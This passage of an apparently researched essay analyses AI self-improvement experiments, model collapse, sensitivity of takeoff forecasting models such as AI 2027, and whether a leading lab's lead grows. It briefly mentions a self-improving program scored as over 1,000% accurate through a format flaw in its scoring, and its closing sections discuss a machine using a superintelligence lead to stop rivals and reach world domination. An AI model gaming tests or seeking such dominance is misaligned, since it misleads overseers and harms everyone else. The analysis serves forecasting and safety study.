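| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Builds only on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system, which can build on any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive of older agents, the system made almost no progress. A harmful change left a worse agent to make the next change, and the system couldn't return to an earlier one. The full system could return to older agents or keep working on a temporarily worse one. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored lower than their parents.

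The version in which the original agent makes all the changes is the most informative about takeoff. Its agents got better at coding, but they didn't make any of the later changes, so their better coding couldn't improve those changes. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. This suggests that the feedback loop added 11 points and that most of the progress came from trying many changes and testing them.

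The starting language model mattered a lot too. Zhang and colleagues took the software of the best SWE-bench agent and ran it with other models. It raised o3-mini's score from 23% to 33%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19% to 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but this is hardly supported by their results on Polyglot, where the improved software raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point each.

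Two later systems relax other restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well whole families of descendants perform, because a high-scoring agent doesn't always produce the best descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), makes the procedure for modifying the system editable as well. The improvement rule such a system begins with is therefore a starting condition, since it can change later.

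### Different results from the same start

Even with the same model and method, results differ from run to run. Language models choose their words partly at random, and an early lucky or unlucky change can affect everything after it. When Zhang and colleagues ran their full system three times on Polyglot, it scored 40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is small compared with most of the differences in the table. They report no repeat runs for the restricted versions or for SWE-bench, where one run took about two weeks.

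Variation between runs can also hide a rare success. If GPT-3.5 has a 12% chance of gaining at least 3% in a run of the Self-Taught Optimizer, as the 25 runs suggest, there is a 53% chance that none of five runs would show such a gain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that researchers who compare improvement procedures start them from the same system, repeat the runs independently and report the uncertainty. Few comparisons of starting models are made with the same care, although they need it too.

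### Does a better starting program stay ahead?

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) tests fairly directly whether an early lead fades. A language model repeatedly rewrote reinforcement learning algorithms for nine simulated control tasks, such as teaching a figure to walk. The researchers ran this search from their own basic programs and again from stronger public ones. The average performance gap between the two sets was 23.4% before the search and 13.1% after it, a reduction of a little under half. On one walking task, the gap fell from 29.8% to 0.2%.

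The search found some of the same innovations from both starting points, which suggests that they improve the algorithms rather than repair a weak program. But the difference between the two starting points grew on two of the nine tasks. The search from the weaker program had failed on one of these, in which a four-legged figure called Ant learns to move. The stronger starting program helped most on tasks where the search made the least progress. The language model doing the search didn't improve, so this experiment tests whether a weak start can catch up under a fixed search process, not what happens when the process itself improves.

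### Checking one's own answers

Countdown and the coding benchmarks have an outside test that separates good attempts from bad ones. Without such a test, a model can still try to improve by generating many answers and training on those it judges correct. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied when this works.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when checking its answers, accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 36 correct and 12 wrong, so 75% of the answers it keeps are correct. The 35-percentage-point difference between this and the original 40% is the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much the model can gain in one round of training on the answers it keeps. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and this training would not improve its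 accuracy.

A model that is already 99% correct can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement, which gives 35/60, or 58%, in the example. On school mathematics problems, this relative gap rose steadily with the compute used to train the starting model, provided the model had to explain its judgements. One of their smallest models gained 3.4 points with a different checking method and a well-chosen cut-off, so their conclusion that small models can't improve themselves is a little too strong.

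Whether a model gains from checking its own answers also depends on the task. On trivia questions, the largest model in one family answered 41% correctly but gained less than one point, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check an answer that depends on it. On four-by-four Sudoku, only the largest model in the same family gained, from about 9% to 26%. The others couldn't check finished grids reliably enough to benefit, although this is normally easy.

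A better starting model didn't keep the process going for longer. When Song and colleagues repeated it with four models of very different sizes, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for all four. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to get a question right in a few attempts, but less likely to get it right at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that a model may reject correct answers that it rarely produces, and then train itself to stop producing them.

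### How rare cases disappear

The loss of rare answers can be much worse when the data is unfiltered. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and called the resulting decline "model collapse".

Suppose that one in every 1,000 passages of human text mentions some unusual fact, and that a model reproduces such frequencies perfectly. It writes 1,000 passages, which become the only training data for the next model. On average, one passage mentions the fact, but there is a 37% chance that none does, and then neither the next model nor any later one learns it. If the fact survives, it can be lost the same way in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A fact that appears in half of all passages faces no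 such risk, since its share would typically drift by only about five percentage points in ten generations.

Larger samples slow this down. With 100,000 passages per generation, the fact would appear about 100 times and would take far longer to disappear by chance. But rarer facts would still be at risk, and real models also introduce systematic errors, which later models can copy.

Keeping the original human data prevents the fact from disappearing from the training data. If each model trains on the original 1,000 passages as well as 1,000 new ones, at least one passage in 2,000 always mentions the fact. The fact can become less common, but a later model can pick it up again even if the generated text loses it. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping even a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the decline. A laboratory's collection of human text is therefore still useful after its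 models have learned from it, particularly if it dates from before AI-written text became common on the web.

An outside check helps in a different way, by adding information about which outputs are correct. Song and colleagues cite research in which a reliable check prevented collapse. But a check can only select from the outputs it receives, so if no model in the chain still produces the fact, even a perfect check won't bring it back.

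### Go without human games

The most famous case of self-training without human data is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games, and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and knew only the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

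AlphaGo Zero also had a better neural network and learning method, so the 100 games don't isolate the effect of the human data. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same kind of network and learning algorithm but started from human games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect either. Still, human games clearly weren't necessary to reach this level of play, and they may have made Master weaker.

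Go has advantages for self-training that most tasks lack. The rules determine the winner of every finished game without error and with almost no computation. A program can play as many games as its computers allow, always against an opponent of its own strength. It can't win by exploiting errors in the scoring, so if it misjudges which moves are good, it will eventually lose games. The program also trains on the same game it will play afterwards, whereas a language model that practises on test problems may learn little about real ones.

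Coding looks similar, because a computer can run a program and test it, but the tests are rarely perfect. In the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment, one scoring formula was written for predictions in a particular format, and a program that used a different format was scored as more than 1,000% accurate. Some ideas in AI research can't be checked without substantial resources.

### Whether data will limit self-improvement

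Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold back AI capabilities. They also cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms have the same effect as more data. For example, if a new algorithm learns as much from one page as an old one learned from two, the effect is the same as doubling the amount of text. If such progress continued, a fixed stock of human text would not become a bottleneck.

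That is a good reply to the claim that laboratories will run out of text, but it works less well for information that the text doesn't contain. More efficient learning won't give a model the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and the trivia questions suggest that self-checking won't either. The models in *Mind the Gap* soon stopped improving, which suggests the same, although they are now old and had no tools or outside tests.

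However, systems that act in the world can collect new information. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) reports that robots whose model was first trained on web data could practice and quickly learn skills far outside their initial human demonstrations. An AI that does research by training small models and measuring the results also produces data that no human wrote. For that kind of work, the supply of data depends largely on how many experiments the AI can run, and therefore on compute.

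How much starting data limits a system therefore depends mainly on how easily the system can check new attempts. A system with a fast and accurate test, as in Go, can outgrow the data it began with. Formal mathematics and some kinds of programming come fairly close to this. Human data may remain important for much longer for judgements that take years to prove right or wrong, such as which research direction to pursue.

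## How forecasting models respond to their starting inputs

Forecasters have built simulations that combine capability, compute, research labour and the growing difficulty of research to predict dates for milestones such as the automation of all coding. Each of these quantities needs a starting value. If a large change in a starting value barely moves the forecast, the real process may be insensitive to that value, or the simulation may be faulty. In the best-known forecast of 2025, the starting capability had little effect in many of the runs because of a shortcut in the code.

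### Testing a model's inputs

Suppose an AI's time horizon is 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 9.4 doublings, or 42 months. The simplest sensitivity test changes one input at a time. Halving the starting horizon or doubling the target adds one doubling, or 4.5 months. Making every doubling take twice as long adds 42 months.

Changing every input by the same percentage can be misleading, because some inputs are much more uncertain than others. If forecasters disagree about the target by a factor of 100, their forecasts will differ by 30 months. A useful test varies each input across its whole plausible range.

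A Monte Carlo simulation varies inputs together. The modeller gives each one a range, then runs the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges, which produces a spread of dates. An input that the modeller leaves fixed adds nothing to the spread, however uncertain it is.

The modeller can then work out how much of the spread comes from each input. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 4 or 8 months, and the number of doublings still needed is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The four possible waits are 32, 48, 64 and 96 months, and their variance (the usual measure of spread) is 560. Someone who knew only the doubling time would expect to wait 40 or 80 months. The variance of those two figures is 400, so the doubling time accounts for 71% of the spread. The same calculation gives 26% for the number of doublings. The last 3% comes from the interaction between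 the two, since each extra doubling adds more time when doublings are slow.

These methods assume that the model's equations are correct. Testing an extreme input can sometimes reveal a bad equation, but a wide spread of predicted dates doesn't show that the modeller has accounted for the possibility that an equation is wrong.

### Two models built on compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, also called the Full Takeoff Model, starts with an estimate of the training compute that AGI would need. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that borrowed many of Davidson's ideas, outlines how the model works in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of the tasks in software and hardware research, which makes effective compute rise faster. Davidson also had to estimate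 the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of the tasks and automating all of them.

The compute requirement and the gap between the two milestones affect takeoff differently. Suppose, ignoring the feedback, that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If both milestones need 1,000 times more compute than expected, takeoff starts three years later and lasts just as long. If only the second milestone does, the gap widens, so takeoff starts on time but lasts three years longer. In this simple version, starting with 1,000 times less compute also delays takeoff by three years without changing its length.

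Davidson's model has been tested more than most. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 draws, and a second one with a more aggressive range for the compute needed to automate every task. It also ranks the parameters by importance, though Epoch AI calls that analysis superficial.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in about 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Correcting inputs that proved wrong within a few years therefore made the forecast roughly a decade earlier.

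Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model puts the same kind of automation in a model of the whole economy, so it also includes the feedback from economic output to investment in compute. With its median parameters, GATE projects AGI in 2034. Epoch AI warns that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns, and that the program can fail to find the correct solution for some combinations of inputs. Epoch AI recommends changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results change a lot.

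Checking for jumps is a good way to find errors, but a jump isn't always an error. The systems that started just above and just below a threshold differed by only 1% or 2%, yet they really did end up far apart. A modeller can often distinguish a real threshold from a numerical error by solving the equations again with smaller time steps. A real threshold should stay where it is, while a numerical error will usually shift or disappear.

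### When one input hides another

Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model, published by Forethought, covers only software progress after AI has automated AI research. Its four main inputs are the initial speed-up from that automation, the return to research, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and how much researchers get in each other's way as more of them work in parallel.

A simplified model shows how one of these inputs can determine whether another matters. Suppose that doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, that extra researchers don't get in each other's way, and that the first doubling takes a month. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, and software improves a little over a hundredfold in a year. Software reaches neither a thousandfold nor a millionfold limit in that time, so the choice between them makes no difference.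 With a return of 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and software reaches even the higher limit within nine months, so the total gain depends on which limit applies.

A forecaster who changed one input at a time, starting from a return of 0.8, would conclude that the limit hardly matters. This is a good reason to sample all the inputs at once, but sampling helps only if the ranges are wide enough. In a discussion of the paper, one of the Forethought model's authors agreed that the model's range for the limit should have been much wider, which would have raised the estimated probability of very dramatic explosions.

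The initial speed-up matters at either return. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of a month, a return of 0.8 would give a gain of roughly 900-fold in a year. To illustrate such gains, Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact figures. The model also assumes its starting state, because it doesn't include the years before AI automates research.

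### AI 2027 and the shrinking doublings

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, and superintelligence follows the same year. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026) that this schedule was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

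The simpler of the two simulations behind the scenario extrapolates METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and grows until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years of work, while the other main forecaster put it at a month and a half. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a "superexponential" trend, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last.

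The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Even infinitely many of them add up to only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. In formula terms, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀(1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

and it becomes infinite at 45 months whatever the starting horizon H₀ is. The starting horizon still affects when the curve reaches a finite target, but much less than one would expect. The table gives the number of months needed to reach 167 hours.

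| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling since the start takes 10% less | Doubling time depends on the horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 34 | 63 |
| 1 second | 86 | 39 | 136 |

With a constant doubling time, starting from a horizon of one second instead of one hour adds 53 months to the forecast. In the AI 2027 version (third column), it adds only 15. The system that starts at one second has gone through almost 12 doublings by the time its horizon reaches an hour, so its next doubling takes about 1.3 months. The system that starts at an hour needs 4.5 months for the same doubling. The two systems progress at different speeds from the same horizon because the simulation bases the doubling time on the number of doublings since the start of the run.

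In the last column, the doubling time depends on the horizon instead. If going from one hour to two takes 4.5 months, then going from one second to two takes 15.6 months, because it happens about 12 doublings earlier on the same curve. Under this assumption, a low start delays the target by more than nine years.

The last column is an example of the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the time horizon and r is about 1.15. Any single run of the AI 2027 version also fits that equation, but k changes whenever the starting horizon does. Lowering the start from an hour to a second while keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months makes k about 3.5 times as large. Someone who lowered the starting horizon in the code, intending to change only that input, would therefore also have raised k, which would have partly offset the lower start.

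### The critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that the superexponential curve always becomes infinite at a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

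The arithmetic confirms this for the superexponential runs. Without any speedup in research from AI, the horizon takes about 37 months to grow from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten-year target, and about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. If every doubling took the same time, the difference would be more than 13 years. The forecast's median moved more than its peak, to 2035 in the nanosecond test, presumably because the runs without superexponential growth did respond to the lower start.

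Two smaller figures in the critique need correcting, though neither affects the main argument. titotal calculates that, if each doubling gets 10% easier, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is 60% easier than going from one day to two. A month is about 4.9 doublings from a day, and 0.9 to the power of 4.9 is 0.6, so the later step takes 60% as long and is 40% easier. titotal also calculates that AI progress in the simulation is 66% faster now than in 2022, based on speed-up factors of about 0.6 then and 1.1 now, but those rounded factors give a figure nearer 80%.

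In December 2025 the forecasters replied in full in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accept that the infinity date ignores the starting horizon, but consider the test unfair. They argue that if AI had a much shorter time horizon today, its current doubling time should also be longer, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on the AI's capability rather than the date. The last column of the table shows this case.

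This is a better account of how capability should work, but the published code didn't adjust the first doubling time automatically. Anyone who changed the starting horizon had to adjust it by hand. The two versions give the same result at the actual starting horizon of 15 minutes, so the shortcut didn't affect the published date, but it made the simulation unsuitable for studying what would happen if AI started out less capable.

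Keeping the first doubling time fixed can be correct when a modeller is testing the effect of measurement error. Suppose METR's measurements are twice as high as they should be, so that a horizon of 15 minutes is really 7.5. The doubling time that METR observed would still be 4.5 months, and the modeller would be right to leave it unchanged. On the superexponential curve with Lifland's target, this error delays the superhuman coder by less than a month. This supports the AI Futures Project's reply that uncertainty about the starting horizon wouldn't have changed its results much. A real difference in capability is a separate question, although a modeller would also test it by changing the starting horizon.

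The 10% reduction per doubling had far more influence. Lowering it to 5% moves the infinity date from 45 months to 90. The original simulation kept the figure fixed, but a later version by Lifland let it vary. He also estimated how much harder short doublings are than long ones, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates implied a reduction of 7% per doubling between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. He admits that these are one person's intuitions, but they suggest that no single percentage describes the whole curve.

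The forecasters still defend superexponential growth and now think they gave it too little weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so a trend that reaches that point must eventually become faster than exponential. They also expect skills such as planning and correcting mistakes to carry over from one long task to another. titotal doubts that this makes long tasks easier for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Even if the argument about infinite horizons is right, it doesn't show how soon growth becomes faster than exponential.

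The past data don't show which growth curve a forecast should use. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the data almost equally well. One curve gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months by then.

### How much the other errors mattered

AI 2027's simulation also made research speed up as AI improved. The speed-up factor was about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's estimate, 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Between those points, the code increased the whole factor in equal percentage steps, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to increase only the part above 1 this way, which would have given 1.87.

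Running the simulation backwards exposed the error. The factor fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had slowed research down before 2025. Correcting the error pushes the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal, a second critic named Peter Johnson, and the team's own checks move the median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lower the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

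The AI Futures Project says revisions of this size are normal for a young field and that 30% is still a substantial probability. That is fair, but a model whose median moves by more than two years after a few corrections gives little support to any particular year.

The forecasters preferred their second simulation, which relies less on the time horizon. It first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, then extends the time horizon, and finally adds estimates for further obstacles such as larger codebases. Using the central estimates and ignoring research speed-ups, titotal counts about 18 months for the time-horizon stage and 24.5 months for the obstacles after it. The starting horizon therefore affects the final date less, but mainly because direct guesses account for more of the total. Removing AI's contribution to research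 still made the median in Lifland's version of this simulation four years later.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group replaced both simulations with the AI Futures Model. It extends the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an automated coder, a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then tracks how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can replace all human researchers. The last stage runs to superintelligence, which AI Futures Project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans at nearly every cognitive task is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

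In this structure, the earlier stages determine the start of the last one, which Davidson and Houlden had to assume. The model can also include growth in compute during takeoff, which theirs leaves out.

The new model gives much later dates than the old one. With Lifland's median parameters, it puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old time-horizon simulation gave January 2027 with superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

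- About two years come from a smaller contribution of AI to research before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old simulation didn't allow properly for research getting harder.
- New parameter estimates add about a year. More than half of that is because time horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than expected.
- Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff adds about a year.
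- Treating experiments as a separate input that can hold research back adds another year.

This breakdown is only approximate because, when changes interact, the years credited to each depend on the order in which the modeller makes them. It still shows that changing how much AI helps with research mattered more than the other changes. Only the slower time-horizon growth, which accounts for about 0.6 years, is clearly a response to new measurements of AI systems.

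The assumption about the time-horizon trend still matters a lot. If Kokotajlo replaces the superexponential trend with an exponential one and leaves his other parameters alone, the automated coder arrives five years later, in 2034. If he also uses the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, it arrives in 2030. In the old simulation, with Lifland's parameters, switching to an exponential trend delayed the superhuman coder by only 20 months. The parameters and milestones differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the smaller delay in the old simulation makes sense because it assumed so much help from AI that even constant doublings passed quickly.

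The new model's results for takeoff vary widely. With Lifland's parameters, 26% of simulations go from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. With the median parameters, better research taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, though, each doubling is faster than the last. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 45 months with the median parameters, but 17 months if each took 30% less time than the last, as in the AI 2027 model.

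Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to go together in the model, partly because the modellers assumed that AIs which improve quickly at coding also improve quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if AI takes longer to reach the critical level, far more compute will have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. A later start could therefore predict a faster takeoff if the extra compute matters more than the assumed link between coding and research taste.

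The model's starting inputs do not include training data. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so varying its inputs cannot show what happens if human data runs short. Lifland suspects that including data would delay his dates slightly. Mainly because of this and the risk of undiscovered mistakes, he moves his own median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, with an 80% range of 2027 to 2085.

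Early in 2026 the team corrected its comparison with the old model, which made the new model's dates slightly later and its takeoff slightly slower. In January it also changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. Visitors who compared the default date before and after this change would have seen the effect of replacing one forecaster's judgements with another's in the same model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to reduce public confusion over these forecasts, and showed that their personal forecasts had shifted gradually.

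### What agreement between models is worth

Several of these models now give similar dates, but for different milestones. The updated version of Davidson's model gives AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, GATE gives 2034, and the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters gives an automated coder in late 2030. An automated coder would still lack many abilities that AGI requires, so the forecasts agree less closely than their dates suggest.

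The models are also not independent. GATE estimates the compute needed for AGI by the same method as Davidson's model, and the AI Futures Model uses parts of both Davidson's model and AI 2027. AI 2027 and its successor rely on METR's time horizon. Davidson and Houlden's model and GATE also share their evidence on the return to research. If one of these shared sources is wrong, several forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and running each model 10,000 times won't correct the error.

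A forecast with different inputs provides better confirmation. The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This calculation doesn't use time horizons or estimates of research taste. But it assumes that growth won't slow until AI dominates the economy, and the project notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

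Disagreement can be more useful if someone traces its source. Tracing the five-year gap between the AI Futures Project's two models led to specific assumptions about diminishing returns and AI's help with research, which others can now examine. This approach can't resolve the gap between titotal's two curves, because both fit the existing data and only later measurements could distinguish between them.

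Those measurements are becoming harder to get. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might have to give up measuring time horizons by 2027, as longer tasks become too expensive to build and test. A few months later, METR's tasks were too short to measure Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, and he wants high-quality studies of that speedup about every six months. Until those studies exist, anyone who starts a time-horizon model from the newest systems has to guess its first input.

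## Whether a small lead over rivals becomes a large one

Most of the forecasting models follow a single leading developer and leave out what happens to its rivals. A well-known argument concludes that a laboratory only slightly ahead at the start of takeoff would end up far ahead. It has four premises:

1. AI's contribution to AI research makes progress accelerate.
2. The leading laboratory keeps most of its gains to itself.
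3. Rivals can't close the gap by copying the leader's methods or buying its technology.
4. A large enough lead in capability gives the leader power over everyone else.

The end point of a growing lead is what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), an online summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, he thought the leading project might gain this advantage even if takeoff wasn't fast. A machine that reached superintelligence months before any other could use that time to stop its rivals from ever challenging it.

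### What acceleration does to a constant lead

If two systems improve along the same curve, the follower stays the same number of months behind. When capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader

2^(L/d)

times as capable as the follower. A lead of four months is a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. If it doubled every week, the factor would be about 170,000. Acceleration alone therefore widens the ratio, even if the leader hides nothing. To stay within a factor of 2, the follower would have to cut its delay to one month and then to one week.

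How much a 16-fold lead helps depends on what the leader has 16 times as much of. Suppose it can run 16 times as many AI researchers as its rival, but both laboratories have the same chips for experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight, the leader gets four times as much research done when the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and less than twice as much when it is 0.5. A shortage of chips for experiments would therefore limit the leader's advantage as well as slow takeoff in general.

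### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local and shared improvement

This arithmetic assumes that the two laboratories work separately. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether they would, in blog posts that make up much of their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected growth to speed up dramatically at some point. Hanson, who thought software copies of human brains would probably come first, guessed that the whole economy would then take between a week and a month to double. Yudkowsky expected the jump to happen inside one AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

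Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and become able to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to back it. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights to be effective, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

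Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs with different designs that saw the same apple would form different internal concepts of it, so neither could load the other's knowledge. Changes to their source code would be just as hard to transfer. An AI would have to understand AI theory to adapt another's improvements to its own design, and by the time one did, takeoff would probably have started somewhere. Each AI's improvements, and whatever it built on them, would therefore stay with that AI.

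Hanson replied that AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than building real systems. New technologies usually start in many versions before common standards emerge, and groups that share standards tend to beat those that work alone and start from scratch.

Hanson has done better on this point, because developers now routinely reuse what one model has learned in other systems. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also mentions that people can merge two related image models by averaging their parameters, though a commenter objects that this seems to work only for that type of model. Language models can learn from one another more simply, through text. In the Countdown experiments, Llama caught up with Qwen by training on solutions Claude had written, without anyone having to translate Claude's internal concepts.

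However, a company can keep its methods secret and its best model in-house even if they would work elsewhere. Whether gains stay inside the laboratory now depends more on what companies choose to share than on whether their systems are compatible. Yudkowsky also doubted that shared progress would protect people, because AIs that traded improvements freely still couldn't install them in human brains. Humanity would then fall behind the whole group of AIs instead of a single one.

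The local version also assumed a very small start. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of one AI and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. Today's leading laboratories are large, well funded and closely watched. They would find it harder to take the world by surprise, but they would also need to grow less to reach global scale.

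### Whether copying keeps up with feedback

How much has to leak for a rival to keep up? Let D be the leader's advantage in doublings, so that 1 means it is twice as capable. Suppose that each doubling of advantage speeds up the leader's progress by φ doublings a year, and that copying speeds up the follower's by c. Then

dD/dt = (φ − c)D

If φ is 0.5 and c is 0.8, a leader that starts out twice as capable as the follower is only 1.17 times as capable after five years. If the leader becomes more secretive and c is 0.2, it is 22 times as capable by then. These numbers are invented, and the two cases differ only in how quickly the follower can copy.

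*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds a similar divide in a fuller model of two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware, and Sytsma ran it with thousands of combinations of parameters. In some runs, the spread of technology and the slow pace of investment shrink an early lead. In others, feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance.

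In Sytsma's model, a small lead can become a large one even if AI doesn't improve AI. A leader that deploys more systems learns more from their use, and its profits pay for more hardware. The follower can delay or prevent dominance gained this way, especially if it acts while the gap is small, but it can do much less about an intelligence explosion that is already under way. The results apply only if AI can fully replace human labour and developers can deploy it reliably, both of which Sytsma assumes.

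Rivals can also trade with the leader, steal from it or form a coalition against it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical analogies that this might not stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, even if takeoff is gradual. A leader can use everything its rivals publish or sell while keeping its own discoveries secret. However, a company that sells nothing has to rely on investors' money. Selling access to its best model brings in revenue, but it also lets rivals use the model for research and train their own models on its outputs.

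Hanson suggested that developers who worried about losing could exchange shares. The losers would then receive some of the winner's profits, though this wouldn't narrow the gap in capability.

### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

Sharing can also affect whether takeoff happens at all. A single developer's reproduction number compares its feedback with the growing difficulty of research, and Burtsev extends this to several developers with a matrix. Each diagonal entry is one laboratory's own reproduction number. Each other entry is how much a small gain at one laboratory raises research productivity at another, divided by how quickly research is getting harder at the second. Small gains grow if the matrix's spectral radius is above 1. The spectral radius here equals the dominant eigenvalue, as in the model of chips, data and algorithms.

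Suppose that laboratories A and B each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and that each also gets 0.4 from the other:

| | Gain made at A | Gain made at B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Effect on B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If laboratory A were alone, a gain of 1 would shrink to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. With laboratory B included, the first cycle turns A's gain into 0.7 at A and 0.4 at B, a total of 1.1. The second cycle gives 0.65 and 0.56, a total of 1.21. The total keeps growing by 10% a cycle because the spectral radius is 1.1, so the two laboratories together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

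Meanwhile, A's lead over B falls from 1 to 0.3 and then to 0.09, so it has almost disappeared even though takeoff has begun. When the laboratories are identical, the total grows if the own number plus the transfer is above 1, but a lead grows only if the own number minus the transfer is above 1. With an own number of 1.2 and a transfer of 0.1, both the total and the lead would grow.

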